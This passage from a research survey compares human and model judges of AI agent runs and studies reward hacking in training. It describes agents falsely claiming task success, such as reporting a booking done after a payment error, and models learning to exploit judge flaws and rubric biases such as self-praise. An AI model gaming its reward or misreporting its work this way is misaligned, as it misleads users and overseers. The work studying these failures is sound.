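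| DRACO, agent as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

On the standard test, DRACO gained 15.9 points over the untrained agent and 5.3 over the agent trained on programmed tests. On unfamiliar apps, its lead over programmed tests shrank to 1.6 points. On *τ-bench*, it gained 4.6 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 5.3 with the agent judging itself.

Not all of the 15.9 points came from informative rewards. Training on random rewards raised the standard score to 74.0%, and the fixed rubric alone raised it to 81.1%. Changing the rubrics and dividing the credit had little effect separately but added 4.2 points together, probably because a judge can trace a specific criterion to particular steps more easily than a general one. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

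The changing rubrics kept providing a useful training signal. With the fixed rubric, the agent passed about 95% of the criteria within 25 training steps, which left little difference between runs. The strength of the judge also seems to have mattered. When the agent wrote and applied its own rubrics, the lead over programmed tests on the standard test fell from 5.3 points to 1.1.

### Learning the criteria from checked results

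Rubrics from a weaker model may not be good enough to replace tests. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report preliminary experiments with coding agents in which rubrics from a relatively weak model could not match rewards from unit tests. They therefore used the tests to improve the rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier runs that had passed or failed the tests, and wrote criteria for each task. The system kept a new rubric only if it ranked those runs more accurately than the previous rubric did.

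During training, the agent stopped after 40 turns, and a judge scored the unfinished run against the rubric. The resulting agent solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs and test results, and 44.5% before training. It also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, though this excludes the earlier runs. The margin of error for each trained agent is about one point and doesn't cover variation between training runs, so the two methods may be equally good.

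The rubrics worked surprisingly well, given that they ranked pairs of runs in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time. Some disagreements may reflect useful work in runs that later failed. These results don't show that rubrics can work without tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned from the tests what to look for. They also don't show that a weaker model's rubrics always fail, since DRACO's self-judging agent did about as well as one trained on tests. DRACO's judge read finished runs in simulated apps, which may be easier to assess than the first 40 turns of a software repair.

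Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used checked results to make a judge less likely to accept false successes. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and applies it to *τ-bench* runs whose outcomes are known from a database check. A model receives the runs that the judge got wrong, along with the correct verdicts, and rewrites the rubric. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, doesn't change. The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had verified the order and whether its tool calls had worked.

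On 62 new runs, the number of real failures that the judge marked as successes fell from 9 to 6, out of 52. In one of the three runs it newly rejected, the booking system had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half, but it is a third. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

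The judge would also have been a poor source of rewards. It accepted only two of the ten real successes, along with six failures. The experiment tested the judge's verdicts and did not train an agent on them.

During training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) judges its own answers to open-ended requests against written rubrics. Its developers keep training the model as a judge on tasks whose results a program can verify. This should keep its judgments consistent with checkable results, but it can't guarantee good judgment on qualities those tasks don't involve, such as whether a report is interesting.

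### How much judgment people keep

People can contribute a lot to a rubric without writing any of it. Lv and colleagues collected about 17,000 expert votes, but a model wrote every criterion in their rubrics.

| Design | What people decide | What models or programs decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Grades and reasons for about 100 rewrites; weights of the criteria | The score of every new rewrite |
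| Loye and colleagues | Kinds of harm, templates and weights for each area | The criteria for each task and the score of each run |
| Lv and colleagues | The better report in each of 5,651 pairs | The criteria, weights and scores for new reports |
| Gandhi and colleagues | The judge's general instructions | The criteria for each task, the scores and the steps responsible |
| Yao and colleagues | The tests that define a successful repair | The criteria and the score of each unfinished run |
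| Quinn and colleagues | The tasks and the database state that counts as success | The criteria and the verdict on each new run |
| Kimi K2 | Written principles and the choice of checkable tasks | The critic's preferences between answers |

Hardly any human judgment about particular tasks remains in DRACO. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked whether the criteria described the tasks faithfully, a check that would require human raters.

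### What the author did not foresee

The main objection to rubrics is that an agent gets no reward for doing anything its rubric leaves out. The heat-pump rubric, for example, has no criterion for checking whether electricity prices fell in the same year. An agent could meet every criterion and still credit the subsidy with an effect that cheaper electricity caused.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that such omissions matter. After a model was trained with rubrics on medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same class without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, so the two sets of judges disagreed on at least 64% of prompts. Training used a strong grader, so mistakes in applying the rubrics are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The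 rubrics rewarded particular content but left out qualities such as conciseness, relevance and factual precision. But the judges without rubrics were also models, and the experiment covered single answers instead of agent runs.

Supporters of rubrics reply that developers can revise them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the agent's mistakes during training to rewrite criteria and change their weights, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. Without this restriction, the rubric could drift away from what people wanted.

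DRACO's results give the reply some support. With step credit, replacing the fixed rubric with ones that change raised success from 81.9% to 85.3% on the standard test and from 59.4% to 61.5% on unfamiliar apps. But programmed tests measured success, so the experiment can't reveal anything that both the tests and the rubrics left out.

Revising the criteria can correct an omission only if a person or model identifies the fault in the agent's runs. A model that doesn't identify a nine-hour layover as a fault won't add a criterion against it, however many flight bookings it is given. If every run has the same fault, comparing the runs won't expose it either. People are more likely to notice such faults, and reviewing new criteria would take them much less time than scoring runs. DRACO's training covered 16 tasks at each of 100 steps, with six runs per task. At five minutes per rubric or run,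 people would need about 130 hours to review the 1,600 rubrics and 800 hours to score the 9,600 runs. They would still need to read some of the runs, because a list of criteria doesn't show what is missing from it.

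## How accurate people and model judges are on the same runs

Asking people to read doubtful runs or review criteria helps only if they judge better than models do, and researchers disagree about how much better they are. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a test of computer-using agents, treats a strong model judge's verdicts as an adequate substitute for human ones. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, found model judges unreliable on both whole runs and single steps. The findings differ partly because the models tested date from 2024 to mid-2026, and partly because some runs are harder to judge than others. People make mistakes too, so a fair test of whether a model's verdicts are close enough to a careful person's to train on has to compare both with more reliable labels.

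### How *OSReward* produced its labels

*OSReward* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison. It started with about 1,500 tasks that its researchers wrote for websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers, and kept the roughly 800 that other annotators found clear and answerable. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks. Software then removed runs spoiled by blocked websites or frozen machines, leaving 1,128 runs.

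Six graduate students in computer science labelled the runs after trying out the applications. Three of them judged each run independently and wrote down their reasons. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The reviewers discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019, of which 440 were successes and 579 failures.

All three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs, and any two of them agreed on 83.3%. The reported "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha is 0.797, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ordinary formula would give about 0.66 for the same figures.

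*OSReward* doesn't report how accurate a single annotator is, but the agreement figures give a range. When annotators split two to one, the final verdict matches either two of them or only one, so an average annotator would match the final verdict on between 83% and 92% of the 1,128 runs. The figure may be slightly higher for the 1,019 runs that were kept, because the discarded runs were probably among the most disputed.

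### What the 27 judges got right

Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The models ranged from GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The table shows some of these models, a judge the researchers trained (OS-Shepherd-9B), and the model they built it from.

| Judge | Released | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy, hard set | Failure recall, hard set |
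|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
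| Qwen3-VL-30B | Late 2025 | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Early 2026 | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | July 2026 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 57.6% |

The researchers treat 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a training reward, and only the top few judges come close to it. Their accuracy is also within the likely range for a single annotator. So on the full set, the best judges of early 2026 were about as accurate as one trained person, but less accurate than three people backed by senior reviewers.

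The hard set contains 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and the researchers deliberately raised its share of failures to about 70%. The published rates imply 86 successes and 198 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 60 of the successes and 138 of the failures correctly, a total of 198 runs. A program that always answered "fail" would also get 198 right, but it would be useless for training because every run would receive the same reward. The program's balanced accuracy, the mean of its recall on successes and on failures, is 50%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The average judge's plain accuracy on the hard set was 52%.

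The judges did better than these results suggest, because the runs were hard for people too. When annotators split two to one, at most two of the three can be right, so their average accuracy on such runs can't exceed 67%. The best judge's accuracy on the hard set was close to that limit.

### Why judges accept failed runs

Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Failures outnumber successes by only 1.3 to 1 in the full set, so most of the imbalance comes from the judges. In two-thirds of all their mistakes, the judges accepted an incomplete task. For example, one task required the agent to run "git status", a command that reports the state of a code project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent described the task as done, and several judges accepted that claim. Their prompt included a warning that an agent's account might wrongly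 claim success.

The best judges were much less lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11.1% of failures and rejected 8.9% of successes.

To find out what drives a verdict, the researchers changed the judges' input or settings one at a time:

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text of the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
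| Show different screenshots, or remove the marks that show clicks | Under half a point | 5–7% |
| Ask the same judge again, with random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

The researchers conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account more than on the screen, which would explain why a confident claim of success misleads them. The experiment supports this only in part. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing the actions, which are legitimate evidence of what the agent tried to do. Removing only the reasoning also lowered accuracy, so the agent's account helped the judges more than it misled them. Removing only the closing claim would have tested more directly whether such claims mislead judges.

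Flipped verdicts do more harm in training than in evaluation. In an average over a thousand runs, flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out, but in training each verdict becomes the reward for a particular run. If random sampling flips 7.5% of verdicts independently, at least one verdict will change in 46% of groups of eight runs. A developer can turn sampling off to make the verdicts more consistent, but they will be no more likely to be right.

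Judges also did worse on long runs. When the researchers tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, agreement with its programmed checks fell from 76% to 57% beyond 16 steps, and the share of failures that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Five final screenshots often can't confirm everything that a long task required. OSWorld's checks also contain errors, so some of these disagreements may not be judging errors.

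Changing how the judges were run had little effect on their accuracy. More reasoning raised the accuracy of the weakest model tested by 2.8 points and that of the strongest by 0.4. A majority vote of the top three judges cost several times as much as the best single judge but was only about one point more accurate, because good judges tend to make the same mistakes. At least one judge was right on 99% of the runs, which the researchers take as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts could help. But that figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because the pool includes very lenient and very strict judges, so one of them will usually be right whatever the outcome.

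### What a reliable verdict costs

Judging all 1,019 runs once cost $86.04 with Claude Opus 4.8, or 8.4 cents per run, and $45.44 with GPT-5.5. The researchers estimate that the 51,200 verdicts for a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Opus and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. A large company could easily afford this, but the researchers consider it too expensive for academic groups, which may need many training runs.

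Cheaper judges do well on ordinary runs. Gemini 3 Flash cost $2.02 for the whole set and came within three points of the best judge, but on the hard set it trailed by 13 points and accepted more than half of the failures.

The researchers built OS-Shepherd to be cheap and less lenient. Several strong judges scored a large collection of new runs, and the researchers kept the roughly 85% on which nearly all the judges agreed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 96,600 examples to reproduce the judges' verdicts and reasoning. Then they briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that it had misjudged at first but got right on some repeated attempts.

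The resulting judge cost $1.36 to run on the full set and would cost about $68 for the 51,200 verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, and the share of hard failures it rejected rose from 14.1% to 57.6%. But it also rejected more real successes, and its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. A 35-billion-parameter version trained the same way was slightly better on the hard set and no better on the full set.

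People labelled none of these training runs. If the strong judges all accept the same kind of false success, OS-Shepherd will learn to accept it too. Keeping only the runs on which they agreed also removed many of the doubtful cases, which are the most useful ones for training a small judge. Still, the 9-billion-parameter version did well when checked against human labels on new runs, so the method transfers a good deal of the larger judges' ability.

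### A blind expert on difficult runs

*SeekJudge* compares a person with several model judges more directly. Its CUAStepBench contains 278 runs across 177 applications, selected because SeekJudge's teacher models found little firm evidence of either success or failure. One annotator checked every label twice. A judge built on Codex then flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 and discarded seven cases they could not settle.

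An independent expert who had taken no part in this process then judged all 278 runs. The expert received the same instructions, screenshots and actions as a model judge would, and matched the final labels 80.9% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that 145 runs were successes and 133 were failures, which makes it possible to calculate failure recall as well:

| Who judged the runs | Models released | F1 | Success recall | Failure recall |
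|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | – | 82.2% | 84.1% | 77% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.9% | 70.3% | 89% |
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | April 2026, December 2025 | 74.9% | 90.3% | 45% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 2026 | 74.2% | 80.8% | 60% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 68.5% | 60.7% | 82% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | July 2026 | 68.4% | 63.4% | 76% |
| Accepting every run | – | 68.6% | 100% | 0% |

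The expert had the highest F1, by more than four points. But F1 ignores correctly rejected failures, so it is a poor measure of how useful a reward is. A program that accepted every run would have matched OS-Shepherd-9B and CUAJudge on F1 without distinguishing successes from failures.

Codex wrongly accepted 15 failures, compared with the expert's 30, but it missed 43 successes, compared with the expert's 23. Overall, Codex was right on about 79% of the runs, two points below the expert, a difference that chance could easily explain with 278 runs. Codex might have been the better source of rewards for a hard task, where false successes do the most damage.

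Codex had an advantage, however, because the same configuration had audited the labels. People made every correction, but they reviewed only the labels Codex had flagged. The 12 corrected labels are 4.3% of the set, which is larger than the accuracy gap between Codex and the expert. The comparison also involves only one expert, on runs chosen for their difficulty. It shows that a qualified person can misjudge almost one difficult run in five, but people may misjudge ordinary runs less often.

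### Web agents and missed successes

The oldest of these comparisons is the least favourable to judges. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, and six experts labelled them. On one subset, a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. The researchers tested 12 judges built on GPT-4o (November 2024 version), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 3.3 (December 2024), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL (both early 2025).

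None of the judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than three in ten of the runs they accepted had failed. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a success recall of 83.1%. In one case, the user had asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but didn't buy it, yet the judge wrote that the purchase had gone through.

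The programmed rules that came with these tasks had the opposite problem. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule, written for the answer "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the right park. On one set of tasks, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the judge and 25.6% according to the rules. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on tasks where the experts had found GPT-4o better.

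Judges have improved on this set since then. Despite being a small model, SeekJudge-9B reached 74.2% precision and 79.2% success recall. Both figures are still too low for a judge to replace the experts. Precision was also lower because the agents failed most of their tasks on the sets for which Lù and colleagues report success rates.

### Single steps and subgoals

Step rewards need a judge that can tell which actions helped, which is harder than judging the outcome. *CUARewardBench* tested seven open models from 2025 on 272 desktop runs and 346 individual steps, labelled by people. The best model, GLM-4.5V (August 2025), was right on 82.0% of outcomes, but no model was right on more than 67.9% of steps. The researchers chose difficult steps, including good actions that few agents would think of and bad ones that looked sensible, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary steps.

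An analysis of 53 wrong outcome verdicts from GLM-4.5V suggests which errors better models could fix. Nineteen came from faulty reasoning, 16 from misreading the screen, nine from misunderstanding an action and eight from not knowing the software. Only one was unavoidable, because the task was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes and no screenshot showed the file's size.

The Tencent team also combined three verdicts from two models and two prompts, accepting only unanimous answers. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected runs were real failures. The published rates imply that the judges agreed on about 65% of runs and only about 45% of steps. A developer could send the remaining runs to people, as in the routing methods described earlier, but the judges disagreed so often that this would reduce human work only modestly.

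CUAStepBench labels every step, which gives a more realistic mix of correct and incorrect steps. Only about 500 of its 5,634 steps were errors. The best judge in the comparison found 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were real errors. The independent expert didn't judge the steps, so there are no human results to compare with these.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for a related task. They divided 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent had to complete in order. For every step of a run, people recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The work took more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the first annotator's labels, which gave a measure of human accuracy. The strongest model judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026.

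| Question | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step pursue? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Was the subgoal complete by the end of the run? | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers so that always giving the more common answer doesn't earn a high score. The reviewers also gave feedback on the labels that serve as the standard, which may have raised the human scores a little.

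The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals, but far worse at recognising progress or impossibility. It called 5.1% of the subgoals impossible, while people called 15.3% impossible. Letting it reason for longer improved most of its scores but made it more likely to call subgoals possible. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since people also disagreed more about progress and possibility than about completion. For example, an edit that adds both a feature and a bug can be judged as progress or not.

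A small error rate on subgoals can add up over a long task, and these tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. If errors were independent, the model judge would be right about every subgoal in 57% of tasks and the human reviewer in 66%. Errors probably cluster in confusing runs, so both figures should be higher. Judging a whole run took a person between five and 20 hours, while judging one with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 82 cents.

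These results support using a strong judge to reward completed subgoals in training, but they give little reason to trust its ratings of whether each click was progress. Judges also had difficulty grading the quality of successful runs. *OSReward* had judges grade how efficiently an agent had worked and whether its actions had stayed within the task. The best judge averaged 63.5%, while giving every run the same grade would score 50%.

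### When most runs fail

The accuracy figures come from sets in which roughly half of the runs succeeded. On harder tasks a judge's precision falls, as the invented example earlier illustrated. If $r$ is the judge's success recall, $f$ its failure recall and $p$ the share of runs that succeed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 had a success recall of 91.1% and a failure recall of 88.9%. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, a judge with these rates accepts about 91 of the successes and 100 of the 900 failures. Only about 48% of the runs it rewards are real successes. The same calculation for other judges gives:

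| Judge | Precision if 50% of runs succeed | If 10% succeed | If 2% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 51% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 48% | 14% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86% | 41% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 35% | 9% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first, although its overall accuracy was almost six points below that of Claude Opus 4.8, because it is a strict judge, which helps when most runs fail. Ranking judges by accuracy on a balanced set can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong one for a hard task. But GPT-5.2 would also miss 27 of the 100 real successes, while Claude Opus 4.8 would miss nine.

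At a 10% success rate, Claude Opus 4.8 would have to cut its false-positive rate from 11.1% to 1.1%, while keeping the same recall of successes, for 90% of the runs it accepts to be real successes. These calculations assume that failures on hard tasks are as easy to recognise as those in the full set. If Claude Opus 4.8 performed as it did on the hard set, its precision at a 10% success rate would be only about 20%.

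Human verdicts have the same problem. If 10% of runs succeeded and error rates matched those on CUAStepBench, where every run was difficult, 29% of the runs the independent expert accepted would be actual successes, compared with 41% for Codex. Replacing the judge with one person who sees the same screenshots would not solve this. More evidence about the final state, or a second reader for accepted runs, might help more.

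### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these five studies trained one agent on human verdicts and another on a model judge's. *SeekJudge* came closest, but it compared training on judges' verdicts with training on programmed checks, not human verdicts. Accuracy on a fixed set of runs isn't enough to show which would train the better agent, because the effect of a mistake depends on which runs it rewards and how often the agent can repeat them.

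A better comparison would use runs drawn at random from an agent in training, so that the sample reflects its real success rate. People and model judges would score the runs from the same evidence. A separate panel would set the labels by inspecting the final state of the computer, without help from any judge in the comparison. If the agent succeeded on 10% of runs, about 960 runs would be enough to measure a false-positive rate near 10% to within two percentage points. The researchers would have to repeat this at several stages of training, since a judge can lose accuracy on new material, as Wahi's judge of code quality apparently did.

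They would then train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, one with rewards from a single human reader and the other with rewards from the judge. The panel would grade both on new tasks without knowing which was which. For the small training run described earlier, the human verdicts would take between 400 and 3,800 hours, depending on how carefully people read. Even the upper figure is less than Wang, Zhang and colleagues spent on their labels. Each version would need several training runs to tell a real difference from chance. If the panel found the two agents equally good, the judge would be close enough to a person for tasks of that kind, even if the two often disagreed about individual runs.

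## How an agent learns to exploit the judge that scores it

A judge's accuracy can fall once training starts, because the agent produces more of whatever the judge accepts. A judge that was right about nine runs in ten at the start can end up rewarding mostly failures.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. They conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than how often it errs. Errors are random if the grader is equally likely to accept any failed response, and equally likely to reject any successful one. They are systematic if they depend on a feature such as format or wording, which a model can learn to produce.

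Let $r^*$ be the correct reward (0 or 1), $\tilde r$ the grader's reward, $\rho^+$ its false-positive rate, and $\rho^-$ the share of real successes it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the correct reward multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. The error rates that *OSReward* measured for Claude Opus 4.8 give a $J$ of 0.80, so random errors at those rates would slow learning by roughly a fifth. Models can often tolerate far more errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned from rewards that were reversed for 40% of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. It still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another model, however, collapsed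 when 30% of rewards were reversed.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, put a fault into the grader for some arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any wrong answer that contained a certain word, the model ended up answering correctly 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the grader accepted these wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't exploit the fault, because doing so earned too little reward compared with solving the problem.

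### Two verdicts on every training run

The best evidence on computer-using agents comes from the training comparison in *SeekJudge*. While a judge supplied the rewards for Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld's programmed checks also scored every training run, without affecting the reward. The table gives averages over the three kinds of task, in percentage points:

| Source of the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the checks' pass rate | Judge minus checks, start | Judge minus checks, end |
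|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| Programmed checks | – | 16.0 | – | – |

The checks confirmed about a sixth of the improvement that CUAJudge reported and about two-thirds of what SeekJudge reported. CUAJudge began stricter than the checks and ended far more lenient, although nobody had changed it. On one fixed collection of runs, a version of CUAJudge built on GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 83.8%, close to SeekJudge's 85.1%, so that test gave little warning that CUAJudge would become so lenient.

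*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias, such as a judge always being a little too generous, shifts the judge's scores by a constant, so it can't make two graders' scores move apart during training. A widening gap is a warning of hacking but not a pure measure of it, because the checks' errors can change too. If an agent learns a valid way to finish tasks that the checks don't recognise, the gap widens without any exploitation.

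In the blind review described earlier, a person overruled the programmed verdict on about 5% of runs from a different collection. A similar error rate here could explain all of SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points, but only a small part of CUAJudge's 25.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a useful reward either, because a strict judge that is hard to exploit can also give an agent little to learn from. OS-Themis had the smallest gap, at 2.9 points, but the agent trained with it improved by only 5.0 points under the checks and did about as badly on new tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge.

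### Which flaw the agent finds first

Most judges have several flaws, and an agent doesn't exploit them all. Lyu and colleagues argue that the first to be exploited depends on the model in training as much as on the judge, because a flawed answer earns nothing until the model happens to produce it. They define a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

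Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of them that have the flaw, and FPR is the share of such responses that the judge accepts. An invented case with 256 responses per step shows why an audit of the judge alone can mislead:

| Flaw | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% of the time | 60% of the time | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% of the time | 90% of the time | 1.2 |

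B would rank as the worse flaw in the audit, but the model earns reward from A more than twice as fast, so it will probably exploit A first.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A judge supplied the only reward, and a hidden checker recorded which answers were right. The team looked for 14 kinds of flawed answer, including meaningless text and unsupported claims of correctness. The original model produced these in 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce them. The team therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with flawed ones mixed in. Each kind of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model.

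The main experiment consisted of 36 training runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four used four judges on hard and easy problems, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no added flaws. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure before training. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted that flaw in six of the 12 runs, and the model's rate of producing each flaw would have predicted it in two. In six extra runs with only two kinds of flaw each, exposure predicted the result correctly every time.

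The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the agent would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate, while the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the agent exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

Flaws took hold after 234 to 804 rewards, so a flaw with twice the exposure took hold in roughly half as many steps. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. By that standard, only flaw A in the invented case would be a danger, at least at first.

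Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. One reason is GRPO's scaling, which gave an accepted flaw on a hard problem about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on an easy one. A flawed answer must also pay better than an ordinary attempt. Lyu and colleagues capture both effects in a second score, where $q_0$ is the share of the model's responses that the judge accepts before training:

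$$p\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

If the judge accepts 20% of responses to hard problems, flaw A scores 0.020 and flaw B scores 0.009. If it accepts 64% of responses to easy problems, flaw A's score falls to −0.002, because an honest attempt now earns a reward more often than exploiting the flaw does. Flaw B still scores 0.003, but this is far too small to matter in a short training run.

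These predictions cover only the first flaw to take hold. Once that flaw appears in most of a group, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. This happened in three of the six extra runs with two flaws, and the replacements had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. In two other runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that had originally prevailed, but another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

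The experiments used one small model that gave single answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers had added the flaws on purpose. The controls showed no exploitation. Agents may not need deliberately added flaws to learn exploitation, because they already make false claims of success. If 20% of an agent's runs end with such a claim and the judge accepts half of those, a batch of 64 runs would contain an average of 6.4 rewarded false successes. The threshold of 1.92 may not apply to agents, but an agent would soon discover a flaw this common.

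### Known biases in a rubric judge

With open-ended answers, it is harder to tell when exploitation starts, because there is no reliable measure of quality to compare with the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got round this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second checked for a particular feature, such as certain words or praise of the response itself, and added 0.5 to the score when it found it. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The model was trained on only the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately.

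They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such biases on two collections of tasks, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to discover before training ended.

The start of hacking varied from step 68 to step 478. It came earlier when the feature tended to occur in good responses. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones:

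| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Six cases are too few to establish a general law, but the explanation is consistent with the exposure account. If good responses often contain a feature, training on those responses makes the feature more common, so it earns the bonus more often. A confident closing message is such a feature for an agent, because successful runs usually end with one.

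Learning to exploit the judge also made the models less capable. On a test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7% and one trained without the bias scored 33.3%, while the models that had learned to collect a bonus scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. On medical questions, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%. Two of the three hacking models kept a small part of that gain, and the self-praising one fell to 36.1%. The decline barely showed on another test that relies on a model judge. The self-praising model, which had lost eight points on following instructions, scored 10.5% there, against 10.3% for the original.

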